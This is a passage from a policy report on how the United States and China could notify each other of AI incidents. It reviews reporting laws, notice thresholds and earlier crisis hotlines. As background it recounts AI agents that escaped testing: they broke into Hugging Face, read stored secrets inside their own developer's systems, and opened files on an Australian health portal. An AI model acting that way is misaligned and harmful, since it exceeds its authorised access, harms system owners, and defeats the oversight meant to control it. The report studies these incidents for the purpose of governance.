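| California, SB 53 | AI developer to the state emergency office | critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, imminent danger to life or of serious injury | AI developer to the police or another suitable authority | critical safety incident | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | AI developer to the Department of Financial Services | critical safety incident | 72 hours |
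| China, critical infrastructure | network operator to its sector regulator and the police | serious damage to networks or data | 1 hour |
| China, central government bodies | the body to its own cyberspace office | same | 2 hours |
| China, other networks | network operator to the provincial cyberspace office | same | 4 hours |

Officials may learn little even from a report that arrives on time. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally. New York asks for the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A reader in Washington might not learn from these which foreign system the agent had entered, or whether it was still there.

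The reports also do not reach Beijing. California's emergency office may send them to the federal government, but it must first weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The law names no federal office to receive them and does not mention foreign governments. New York's reports go to a financial regulator. European law is more helpful. Arnold and Llerena point to a clause of the EU's AI Act that lets officials share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements.

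A federal reporting duty could replace this arrangement fairly easily. California's law lets the state accept an equally strict federal rule in place of its own, and New York's has a similar provision, according to Davis Polk. For now, the fastest route is a phone call. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face. But nobody in Washington is publicly responsible for passing such a call on to China.

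### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and asks for four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of the company's board should receive the reports.

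On 3 December the White House announced that the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they will put the controls in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day.

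These measures could help with detection, where OpenAI went wrong in June. An internal team with real authority might have questioned the decision to let the test continue. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, so one company may miss a problem that another would catch. The published commitments send the findings to the board and set no deadline for telling the government about an incident, so a company could meet every date in the Accord without Washington learning that its agent had entered a Chinese system.

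### Telling a government in China

China's main rules are the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. They sort incidents into four grades and require reports of the top three. An incident falls into the lowest of those three grades if, for example, it exposes the personal data of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000. If the operator cannot determine the cause in time, it can report the basic facts first and send the analysis later.

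For incidents in the two highest grades, a sector regulator that receives a report has half an hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, and a provincial office has an hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration. News of a major attack on an ordinary company should therefore reach Beijing within five hours of the company discovering it. China's national computer emergency centre already deals with foreign counterparts, so on paper China is closer than the United States to having an office that could notify the other government.

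But those rules are about damage to networks in China. If a Chinese laboratory's agent escaped from a test and read files at an American agency, there might be no damage in China, and the laboratory could argue that it had nothing to report. The AI-specific rules do not clearly close this gap. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content and users who exploit a service for illegal purposes, but set no deadline in hours. They also cover only services offered to the public in China, not models in internal testing.

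Under both systems, a laboratory can lawfully say nothing when its agent quietly enters a computer in the other country. California's law applies to developers but usually requires a report only after someone is hurt, and China's rules require fast reporting but focus on victims in China. Chinese developers have disclosed no such event, but KQED rightly warns that this doesn't prove that none has happened.

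### Where to set the threshold

If the report does reach a government, officials then have to decide whether to tell the other side. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic reporting systems and then an agreed threshold. He thought some technical staff would have to work on this full time, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions.

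Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The two tests differ in some ordinary cases, such as unauthorised access that causes no serious harm.

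| What an American agent does in China | Triolo's access test | Chan's harm test |
|---|---|---|
| Opens restricted files at the health ministry and changes nothing | notice | no notice |
| Tries to enter the same system and fails | no notice | no notice |
| Shuts down a hospital for a day | notice | notice |
| Breaks into a hospital's booking system, which staff restore within minutes | notice | no notice |
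| Causes heavy stock market losses through an account it is allowed to use | no notice | notice |

Chan's test would keep the number of messages low, which would make officials more likely to read them, but the sender often can't apply it. OpenAI's records can show that an agent opened a file on a foreign server, but not whether the file mattered or whether a hospital stopped admitting patients. The American proposal, which would cover incidents that could threaten national security, has the same problem, because an official in Washington would have to guess how much a Chinese ministry's files matter to China's security. Arnold and Llerena make a similar complaint about the state laws, which require facts that only a report would bring to light.

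An access test suits the sender better. OpenAI has suggested a similar test for California, where it wants the law to require monitoring for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI is being sued over its incidents, so it has an interest in shaping the definition, but the one it proposes would have covered its own worst incident.

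Read literally, Triolo's wording is too broad, because "in either country" would require Washington to tell Beijing about a break-in at an American company. It also omits some failed attempts that matter. If an American agent repeatedly tried and failed to enter the control system of a Chinese power grid, it would do no harm, but Chinese analysts could interpret the attempts as preparation for war.

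A workable rule might combine the tests. Each government would send a short notice when an agent entered a system in the other country without permission, or repeatedly tried to enter a government network or critical infrastructure there. It would also report any serious harm. This rule would produce more notices than Chan's test. The total could be large if Bonta's count of 80 incidents at one company is right, but a small office could handle it if only incidents affecting the other country counted.

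Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Under her approach, a report about the health ministry's files could stay with technical staff, while a report of an intrusion into a missile warning network would go to the two presidents.

Even a fast notice may be too slow for that last kind of case. In proposals reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describe incidents in which a government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Jiang wants a separate military hotline for such incidents and a rule that AI must never attack nuclear command systems on its own. Even China's rules give the operator of a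 critical network an hour to make its first report, so the two governments would have to rely mainly on prevention.

The threshold may also depend on the federal definition of super intelligence, which an executive order of 29 September required the government to propose within 60 days. A narrow definition could exclude an older model even if it shut down a Chinese hospital.

### Clearing, sending and answering the notice

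Before a notice left Washington, several agencies would want to read the draft. The FBI might have a criminal investigation open, and intelligence officials might want to protect their sources. The company's lawyers would worry about admissions, since OpenAI faces Bonta's lawsuit and inquiries from other states. Everyone would want to leave out the technical method. The agents that reached Hugging Face had used a previously unknown flaw, and describing it before the software's maker fixed it would have given Beijing a way into other companies' networks.

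Chinese law creates a similar problem. China's 2021 rules on software flaws require companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, and bar people from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory would therefore have to go through its own government to warn an American agency.

Clearance can delay a notice too long or remove so much that it becomes useless. A short first message would avoid most of the arguments. It could say which system the agent had entered and when, whether the agent had been stopped, and that no government had ordered the intrusion. Beijing could act on that without details of the flaw. For domestic reports, Arnold and Llerena also recommend a simple notice at once and a fuller account after the emergency.

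To send the notice, the official then needs an address, a way to prove that the message is genuine, and a counterpart on duty to receive it. An office that answers the phone only during working hours would miss a good part of any fast incident. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and when it is 6 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco in July, it is 9 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

The receiving government has to compare the notice with its own records. The Cyberspace Administration would probably ask the ministry to look for activity at the stated times, but it could do little if told only that an agent "may have accessed systems in China". Even with precise details, the check may fail if the intruder has altered the ministry's logs. Beijing may also hesitate to answer, because a reply would show Washington how much Chinese defenders had detected. A bare acknowledgement followed by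 a request for one more fact would confirm receipt while revealing very little.

### The Hugging Face attack with a Chinese victim

The Hugging Face dates show how much an existing, staffed channel could have done if the agents had attacked a Chinese ministry on the same days and the ministry had noticed the attack as quickly as Hugging Face did.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened | What the channel could have carried |
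|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | the agents attacked | a question from Beijing, to which Washington had no answer |
| 16 | the victim disclosed the attack | the same question with evidence attached |
| 20 | OpenAI identified its agents | the first American notice |
| 21 | OpenAI told the public | details that OpenAI had not published |

Under Chinese rules, a ministry has two hours to report a serious incident to its own cyberspace office, which has another hour to pass a major one to the Cyberspace Administration. Within three hours of the discovery, Beijing could have known that something was attacking a ministry at machine speed, and some of the evidence would have pointed to an American company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".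 Chinese officials could easily have thought so too. They would have had nine days from the start of the attack, including a week after it ended, to decide on a response before Washington could explain anything.

During that week, Washington could honestly have said only that it had not ordered the attack and would ask the laboratories. A quick question from Beijing might still have shortened the search by prompting OpenAI and Hugging Face to compare records earlier. The two companies first spoke at about the time OpenAI identified its agents. But OpenAI may have called only because it had already identified them, in which case an earlier question would have helped less.

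OpenAI told the public a day after it learned of the incident, and its statement named one of the two models involved. A private notice would have arrived at most a day before the public statement. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, though, the company might not have published so fast, and Washington might have asked it to wait, so the channel could have mattered more than that one-day gap suggests.

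A message on 20 July would also have needed careful wording. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents got into the company's internal systems on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets there. An assurance that everything was under control could have been false when Washington sent it, and Beijing would then have had good reason to doubt the next notice.

### The Australian portal with a Chinese victim

The Australian incident was quieter and took far longer to come out. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on a government health portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

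If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry that noticed nothing, no notice could have gone through a channel before August, when OpenAI found out. That was 44 to 74 days after the event, depending on the day OpenAI found out, and the company then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the victim. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, and a legal deadline could have shortened the second. However, an agent that opens files and hurts nobody would probably not trigger California's law or New York's.

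People could reasonably disagree about whether this incident deserves a notice. It meets Triolo's test but not Chan's, and after 84 days there was no emergency left to manage. The better argument for sending a notice is that an innocent explanation would have been harder to offer once a Chinese investigator had found the traces.

OpenAI told Australia, a close American ally, directly. It would probably have been much more reluctant to write to a Chinese ministry without first asking Washington, and asking would have added a clearance process. A notice dated 10 September would also have arrived ten days before Bessent and He opened their AI talks in New York and two weeks before Xi's state visit. Some American officials would have wanted to hold it until after the summit, and Bessent might have wanted to use it to show He why the two countries needed a channel.

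## What earlier hotlines and notification agreements achieved

Washington has shared a crisis line with Moscow since 1963 and with Beijing since 1998, and almost every country has accepted a legal duty to report dangerous disease outbreaks. Rivals have exchanged prompt messages through some of these arrangements for decades, but others failed when a government had bad news to send. The difference depends on what triggers a message, how soon it is due, who answers it, and whether the other side would have found out anyway.

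### The Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect its dispatches to Moscow. According to Lawfare, a national security website, the ambassador later recalled that his staff "could only pray" the man would go straight to the company's office.

The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), required each to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum was binding, but it did not oblige either leader to send or answer messages.

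Operators tested the Washington-Moscow teletype link every hour, but until June 1967 it otherwise carried only New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident, a research website. On 5 June, the first morning of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59. President Lyndon Johnson approved a reply at 8:47, and it arrived in Moscow at 8:59, according to a note on the Office of the Historian's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Transmission took two minutes of that hour. The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

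Some of the most useful hotline messages concerned the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June 1967. Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have seen warplanes heading for the fighting and concluded that the United States was joining in. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. A notice about a runaway AI agent would similarly help keep the other government from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack.

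The line also carried threats. On 10 June Kosygin warned of Soviet military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved an American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Simon and Simon write in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* that Moscow started most of the exchanges. They consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, partly because ordinary diplomacy could not keep up with it. That is less of a problem for an incident notice, which only has to convey a few facts.

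### False alarms, ships and duty officers

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement on nuclear accidents, which is probably the closest Cold War parallel to a requirement to report an escaped AI agent. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they created the same risk.

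Its record is poor for accidents that were easy to hide. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because training data had got into the live system. Fighters took off before officers found the mistake. Newspapers soon reported the error, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer judged the alarm false, and the Soviet government kept the episode secret until the 1990s. Neither government is known to have notified the other in either case.

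Both governments could have argued that their officers caught the error before it created a risk of war, and that they therefore had nothing to report. The agreement left it to the government that had made the mistake to judge whether there had been such a risk.

Moscow behaved differently in October 1986, when a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, informed President Ronald Reagan of the fire within about a day. The submarine had surfaced where American aircraft could photograph it, and Gorbachev had spent months answering criticism of Soviet secrecy over Chernobyl.

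The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with events that both sides could see. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, stop aiming guns and missiles at each other in mock attacks, and give three to five days' warning of exercises that endangered shipping. Naval attachés exchanged complaints, and delegations met every year to review them. American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and roughly 40 a year by the mid-1970s.

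Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of that decline. But the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut many other contacts. Both had crews at risk, and admirals could discuss a near miss without settling the wider Cold War dispute. The agreement worked less well when the two sides disagreed about whether a ship had the right to be there at all. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters in the Black Sea that Moscow claimed.

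A 1987 agreement created the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which opened the next year in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, with staff on duty day and night. They send the missile launch notices required by the 1988 agreement, along with notices under other arms control treaties. By early 2023, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

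This traffic is valuable because most of it is routine. Officers on both sides know the format, notice when a message is missing, and don't need a minister's permission to receive one. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it gave Washington about 30 minutes' warning through the centres before firing a new missile at Ukraine, although it said no agreement required the warning.

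In 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to also use the centres for notices about cyber incidents that could look like an attack. Three years later the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The warning reached the right office, but Russia continued to deny that it had done anything.

### Chernobyl, Wuhan and the duty to tell

Missile launches make legal duties to notify look more effective than they are, because the other side's satellites will see the launch anyway. Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks are a harder test, because the responsible government often knows first and reporting can harm its interests.

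The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification. If an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the state responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each party to the convention must also name a contact point that is available around the clock. The United States and China have joined.

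Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at its Fukushima plant on the day of the 2011 tsunami, but the whole world was already watching. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, at levels too low to harm anyone there. Olivier Masson and colleagues later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear fuel plant. Russia's nuclear company denied that its plants were the source, and no government has accepted responsibility. Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify, because the duty covers only releases that matter for safety in another country.

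The International Health Regulations contain a clearer trigger and a deadline in hours. They are binding and covered 196 countries in early 2020. Officials assess whether an unusual outbreak is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. When the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it can ask the government about it, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

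Doctors in Wuhan reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to local officials in late December 2019. On 31 December the WHO's office in China found a public notice about the outbreak on the Wuhan health commission's website, rather than receiving it through the official contact point. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January, and China reported 44 cases in its reply on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about then, but the genome was not public until a Shanghai scientist's team released it on 11 January. The government confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

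China could defend part of this record, because the 24 hours run from the assessment and officials facing a new disease didn't know how dangerous it was. But starting the 24 hours at the assessment gives local officials a reason to delay finishing it. Wuhan police also reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. A rule that required an AI notice within a day of a company confirming that its agent was responsible would create the same problem, because the company could postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

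The International Health Regulations provide no penalty for a late notice, and a country that reports an outbreak quickly may suffer more than one that delays. South Africa told the WHO about the omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days the United States, Britain and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

Legal obligations therefore did not produce prompt notice in Wuhan, or after the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. They may still have made some difference in Wuhan, because the WHO had a recognised right to question China. Chinese officials had volunteered nothing through the official contact point, but they answered the WHO two days after it asked. A duty to answer may be easier to enforce politically than a duty to report unprompted, since everyone involved knows that a question has been asked.

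### The links between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have many agreements on communication. In January 1998 their defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, and a presidential phone link followed in April. The maritime agreement now provides for an annual meeting led by generals or admirals and for working groups that usually meet twice a year, according to United Daily News. It commits the two militaries to hold consultations but sets no deadline for reporting an accident.

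Three years later an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), an account of the two countries' crisis lines, reports that the foreign ministry in Beijing took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. American officials spent years negotiating a direct link to China's defence ministry and reached an agreement in February 2008.

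The Defense Telephone Link was most useful in autumn 2020. Beijing had interpreted a series of American moves as preparations for an attack on Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, according to Crisis Group's *Risky Competition*. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not start a crisis before the election. The Pentagon knew of the Chinese worries partly because participants in Track II talks, in which experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments, had passed them on, Freeman and McFarland write. In late October the two militaries also met by video for their first working group on crisis communications. The Chinese side included officers from the command responsible for the South China Sea, according to Defense-Aerospace (2020).

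By contrast, China refused a call on the defence link during the balloon episode of February 2023. A Chinese balloon drifted across the United States for days, and only after the Pentagon made the flight public did Beijing explain that it was a civilian weather airship blown off course, by its account. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked for a call, but his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, turned him down. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

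An escaped AI agent would create a situation similar to the balloon incident, with one government claiming that its agent had entered the other's territory by accident. American officials did not believe China's claim that the balloon was for weather research, and the Pentagon said it had found surveillance equipment. Austin and Wei already disagreed about what the balloon was, so a call might not have changed any minds, but it could have reduced the risk of either side misreading the other's next move.

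China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* treats such refusals as deliberate. On this account, Beijing answers calls when it fears escalation and ignores them when it doesn't, so silence is somewhat reassuring. That fits the contrast between 2020 and 2023. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese officials can't speak to a foreign government until the leadership has agreed on a position, which may take days. This could easily explain a 12-hour delay after a collision, but a public refusal with a stated reason appears deliberate.

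The record may make the defence link look worse than it is, because American officials complain publicly when China doesn't pick up but say less about calls that go smoothly. Even so, an American official with an urgent AI notice could not tell from an unanswered call which of the two explanations applied.

### Rules that worked when the leaders wanted them to

In late 2014 Obama and Xi announced two non-binding memoranda between their militaries. One covered notification of major military activities, and the other set rules of behaviour for ships that met at sea. Rules for aircraft were added in 2015. The memoranda were supposed to prevent another collision like the one near Hainan.

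The Pentagon recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, although the rules of behaviour applied throughout (Clark, *U.S., Chinese Military Officials Resume Talks on Operational Safety*). Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024) reports that, according to American officials, the dangerous intercepts of their forces stopped after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Chinese pilots had probably known the safe distance all along, and the intercepts stopped because their commanders wanted something different.

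The timing also shows that the talks had little to do with the end of the intercepts. China had suspended the maritime meetings in 2022 along with its other military contacts, and they resumed in Hawaii only in April 2024, after the intercepts had stopped. There, 18 representatives from each side presented cases in which they thought the other had behaved dangerously. Such sessions may help pilots stay careful, but they can't prevent harassment that a government has ordered.

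The cyber agreement of September 2015 had a similar history. Besides the promise on trade secrets, Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would respond in good time to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would review the arrangement twice a year, and a hotline would handle requests that stalled. The hotline began in 2016, but no public record shows anyone using it in a serious dispute. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the ministerial talks with a new dialogue, which soon lapsed.

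The non-binding promise on hacking may have had more effect than the hotline. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, found a steep fall in break-ins by China-based groups. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also pointed to Xi's military reforms and American pressure. The episode is some evidence that a political commitment can work while both leaders care about it, but it doesn't show that a hotline will last once they stop caring.

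### Why Beijing distrusts crisis lines

American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety device that nobody could sensibly oppose. Many Chinese strategists see it as a favour to the side taking the risks, a view Freeman and McFarland call "seatbelts for speeders". American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, while Chinese ones rarely operate close to America's. They reason that if a phone call can resolve every collision, Washington can keep sending planes.

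Hu Bo, who directs a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University, writes in an article quoted by China Brief that preventing incidents is only one purpose of crisis management. He says a major power also wants to limit its adversary with little effort and protect its own freedom of action. He also argues that the Soviet Union could bargain with the United States as a military equal and that China can't. Wang Xue of Nanjing University says China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve", and that this pressure can prevent escalation. Two scholars at China's National Defence University, Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, doubt that crisis-management measures solve problems in time or address the deeper dispute between the two countries.

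China's armed forces say something similar in milder language. According to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), the Chinese navy agreed after maritime talks in May 2026 that communication helps front-line troops avoid misjudgements, but in the same statement it condemned "close-in reconnaissance" and American actions that it said used free navigation as a pretext. Beijing thinks the safest course is for the reconnaissance flights to stop.

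Chinese experts disagree about this more than their government's conduct suggests. Hu Bo himself wants a hotline between regional commanders, and other scholars have proposed one between coast guards. CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* introduces translated Chinese articles that recommend more channels and rules, but notes that the government has shown little interest in following such advice. China also runs at least six hotlines with India that let local commanders along their disputed border talk immediately. Chinese soldiers there stand close to armed opponents, so China gains as much as India from a quick call.

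The Americans reply that misjudgement is dangerous whoever is to blame for the quarrel. The Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) records that the Pentagon told Chinese officers it wanted a wider range of contacts. In remarks published by the department, an American defence official said that these contacts should last "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". This addresses the fear of accidents but not the Chinese complaint that American operations cause them.

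After China cut the contacts, American planes kept flying near its coast in 2022 and 2023, as the number of intercepts shows. One interruption of about fifteen months can't prove that hotlines never encourage risk, but it suggests that Washington has stronger reasons for its patrols than having a hotline.

The Chinese argument applies easily to AI. American companies are building the most advanced agents and have lost control of several. A Chinese official could see an incident channel as a way for Washington to apologise for each escape while the companies carry on. But the companies are competing for customers, and OpenAI seems unlikely to test its agents less carefully because an official in Washington can write to Beijing. American officials, for their part, might worry that Beijing would use the channel to escape retaliation for a deliberate break-in.

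### The military channels in late 2026

The two militaries have resumed regular talks. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the crisis communications working group that began in 2020. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry confirmed the meeting ten days later and said it was the group's fourth.

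Chinese and American naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. They reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In September, the Chinese general responsible for the Taiwan Strait met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, after a two-year break in talks at that level.

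The memorandum on crisis communication promised at the September summit is still unfinished. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, the South China Morning Post reported in mid-November that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what it should cover. One of the Post's sources said that Beijing seemed keen to conclude it. In early December the Post still described progress as slow, in an article that The Korea Times carried under the title *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*.

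This reverses the usual story of an eager Washington and a reluctant Beijing. But China's willingness to sign a memorandum is weak evidence that it will use the channel in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland find that Beijing has often negotiated new crisis mechanisms after a period of tension, because the talks help to repair relations, and then declined to use them in the next crisis.

The existing talks also do not involve very senior officials. An unnamed Chinese analyst told the Post that the working group was too junior and that the maritime mechanism could handle a close encounter between ships but not a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. Another source said there was still no "institutionalised" crisis management at the level of the top leaders, according to Interfax. An AI agent inside a missile warning network would be a crisis at that level. The officers who meet most often would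 have no authority to deal with it, and the ministers who might have that authority use a link on which a call takes two days to arrange.

### Which AI incidents resemble the cases that worked

The arrangements with good records mostly covered events the other side could see for itself. Both sides ran similar risks, so each expected to receive useful messages as well as send embarrassing ones. The busiest channel had staff on duty, and routine traffic kept them in practice and the equipment tested. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a similar lesson from the maritime agreement. They say talks between Washington and Beijing last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both governments benefit.

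There are only a handful of cases, and several of the features occur together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Visibility probably matters most. The same Soviet government that kept quiet about Chernobyl in the spring of 1986 reported a burning submarine later that year.

A collision involving an AI-controlled naval drone would best fit the pattern of the earlier agreements that worked. Both navies would see it, both are building such drones, and their officers already meet twice a year to discuss close encounters. But those meetings would be too slow, because they review incidents months later.

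Criminal attacks that use AI come next. They threaten both countries, and both have emergency centres that handle technical warnings every day. A bank or hospital knows when its computers stop working, but it can't see who attacked them or whether AI was involved. The 2015 cyber agreement covered much of the same cooperation, so the two governments have at least agreed to such exchanges before. An accident in one country's power grid is just as visible, but it usually threatens only that country.

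An AI agent escaping quietly is the kind of incident least like those that earlier hotlines and agreements handled well. The victim may see nothing, as with the Australian health portal, and the company may not know for weeks. American laboratories would probably send most of the notices for now, so the two sides would not be equally exposed, and neither has an office that could develop a routine for handling them. The closest precedents are the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, when the government that knew about the danger also decided that it wasn't serious enough to report.

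The table lists the components of each precedent. "Binding" describes the agreement's legal status, and several of the agreements do not require the parties to send a message.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Who answers | Legal force | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow hotline, 1963 | a leader's decision in an emergency | none | the other leader | binding, but only to maintain the link and deliver messages | 20 messages in six days of war in 1967 |
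| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | unexplained incident that could start a nuclear war | immediately | the other government, mainly by hotline | binding | no known notice of the 1979 or 1983 false alarms |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | dangerous encounters and exercises | 3 to 5 days ahead for exercises | naval attachés and yearly delegations | binding | serious incidents fell by more than half |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | events listed in arms agreements | varies; 24 hours ahead for missile launches | duty officers | binding | tens of thousands of routine notices |
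| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | significant release that may cross a border | "forthwith" | national contact points and the IAEA | binding | same-day report in 2011; no state admitted the 2017 release |
| Health regulations, in force since 2007 | possible international health emergency | 24 hours after assessment | national contact points and the WHO | binding | the WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a website |
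| US-China maritime agreement, 1998 | scheduled meetings | none for accidents | military delegations | binding, but only to consult | no help in 2001; suspended 2022 to 2024 |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | request for a call | about 48 hours to arrange | defence ministers or senior officers | no duty to answer | worked in 2020, refused in 2023 |
| Military memoranda, 2014 | major activities and close encounters | no general deadline | defence ministries | non-binding | over 180 risky intercepts from 2021 to 2023 |
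| Cyber agreement, 2015 | request for help with malicious activity | "timely" | police and security officials | non-binding | hotline set up in 2016; no known use in a serious dispute |

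## What a channel could and could not do while chip controls stay

The September promise to establish an incident channel could lead to anything from a pair of telephone numbers to foreign inspectors in data centres. In mid-November the notice mechanism was not yet operational, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters. Researchers in both countries have published proposals covering most of the range of possible channels. The chip export controls would hardly affect the least demanding proposals but would make the most demanding close to impossible.

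| Arrangement | What it would deliver | What each side would reveal | Could it run with chip controls in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named contacts and test messages | someone to reach at any hour | which office answers, and how fast | yes |
| Voluntary notices | warnings the sender wants to give | basic facts about an incident | yes |
| Duty to notify defined events | warnings the sender would rather not give | embarrassing incidents too | yes, but hidden breaches would be hard to find |
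| Joint technical work after an incident | a shared account of the cause | activity logs and model behaviour | probably only if both sides leave out the hardware |
| Exchange of testing methods | better checks before release | which dangers each side looks for | yes, for general methods |
| Inspection or verification | proof that each side keeps to agreed limits | where its chips are and what they do | very unlikely |

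### Named contacts, and who would answer

The least demanding proposal comes from Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS in Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. She argues that both governments still have to build much of their capacity to handle AI incidents, so they should begin with something they can already do.

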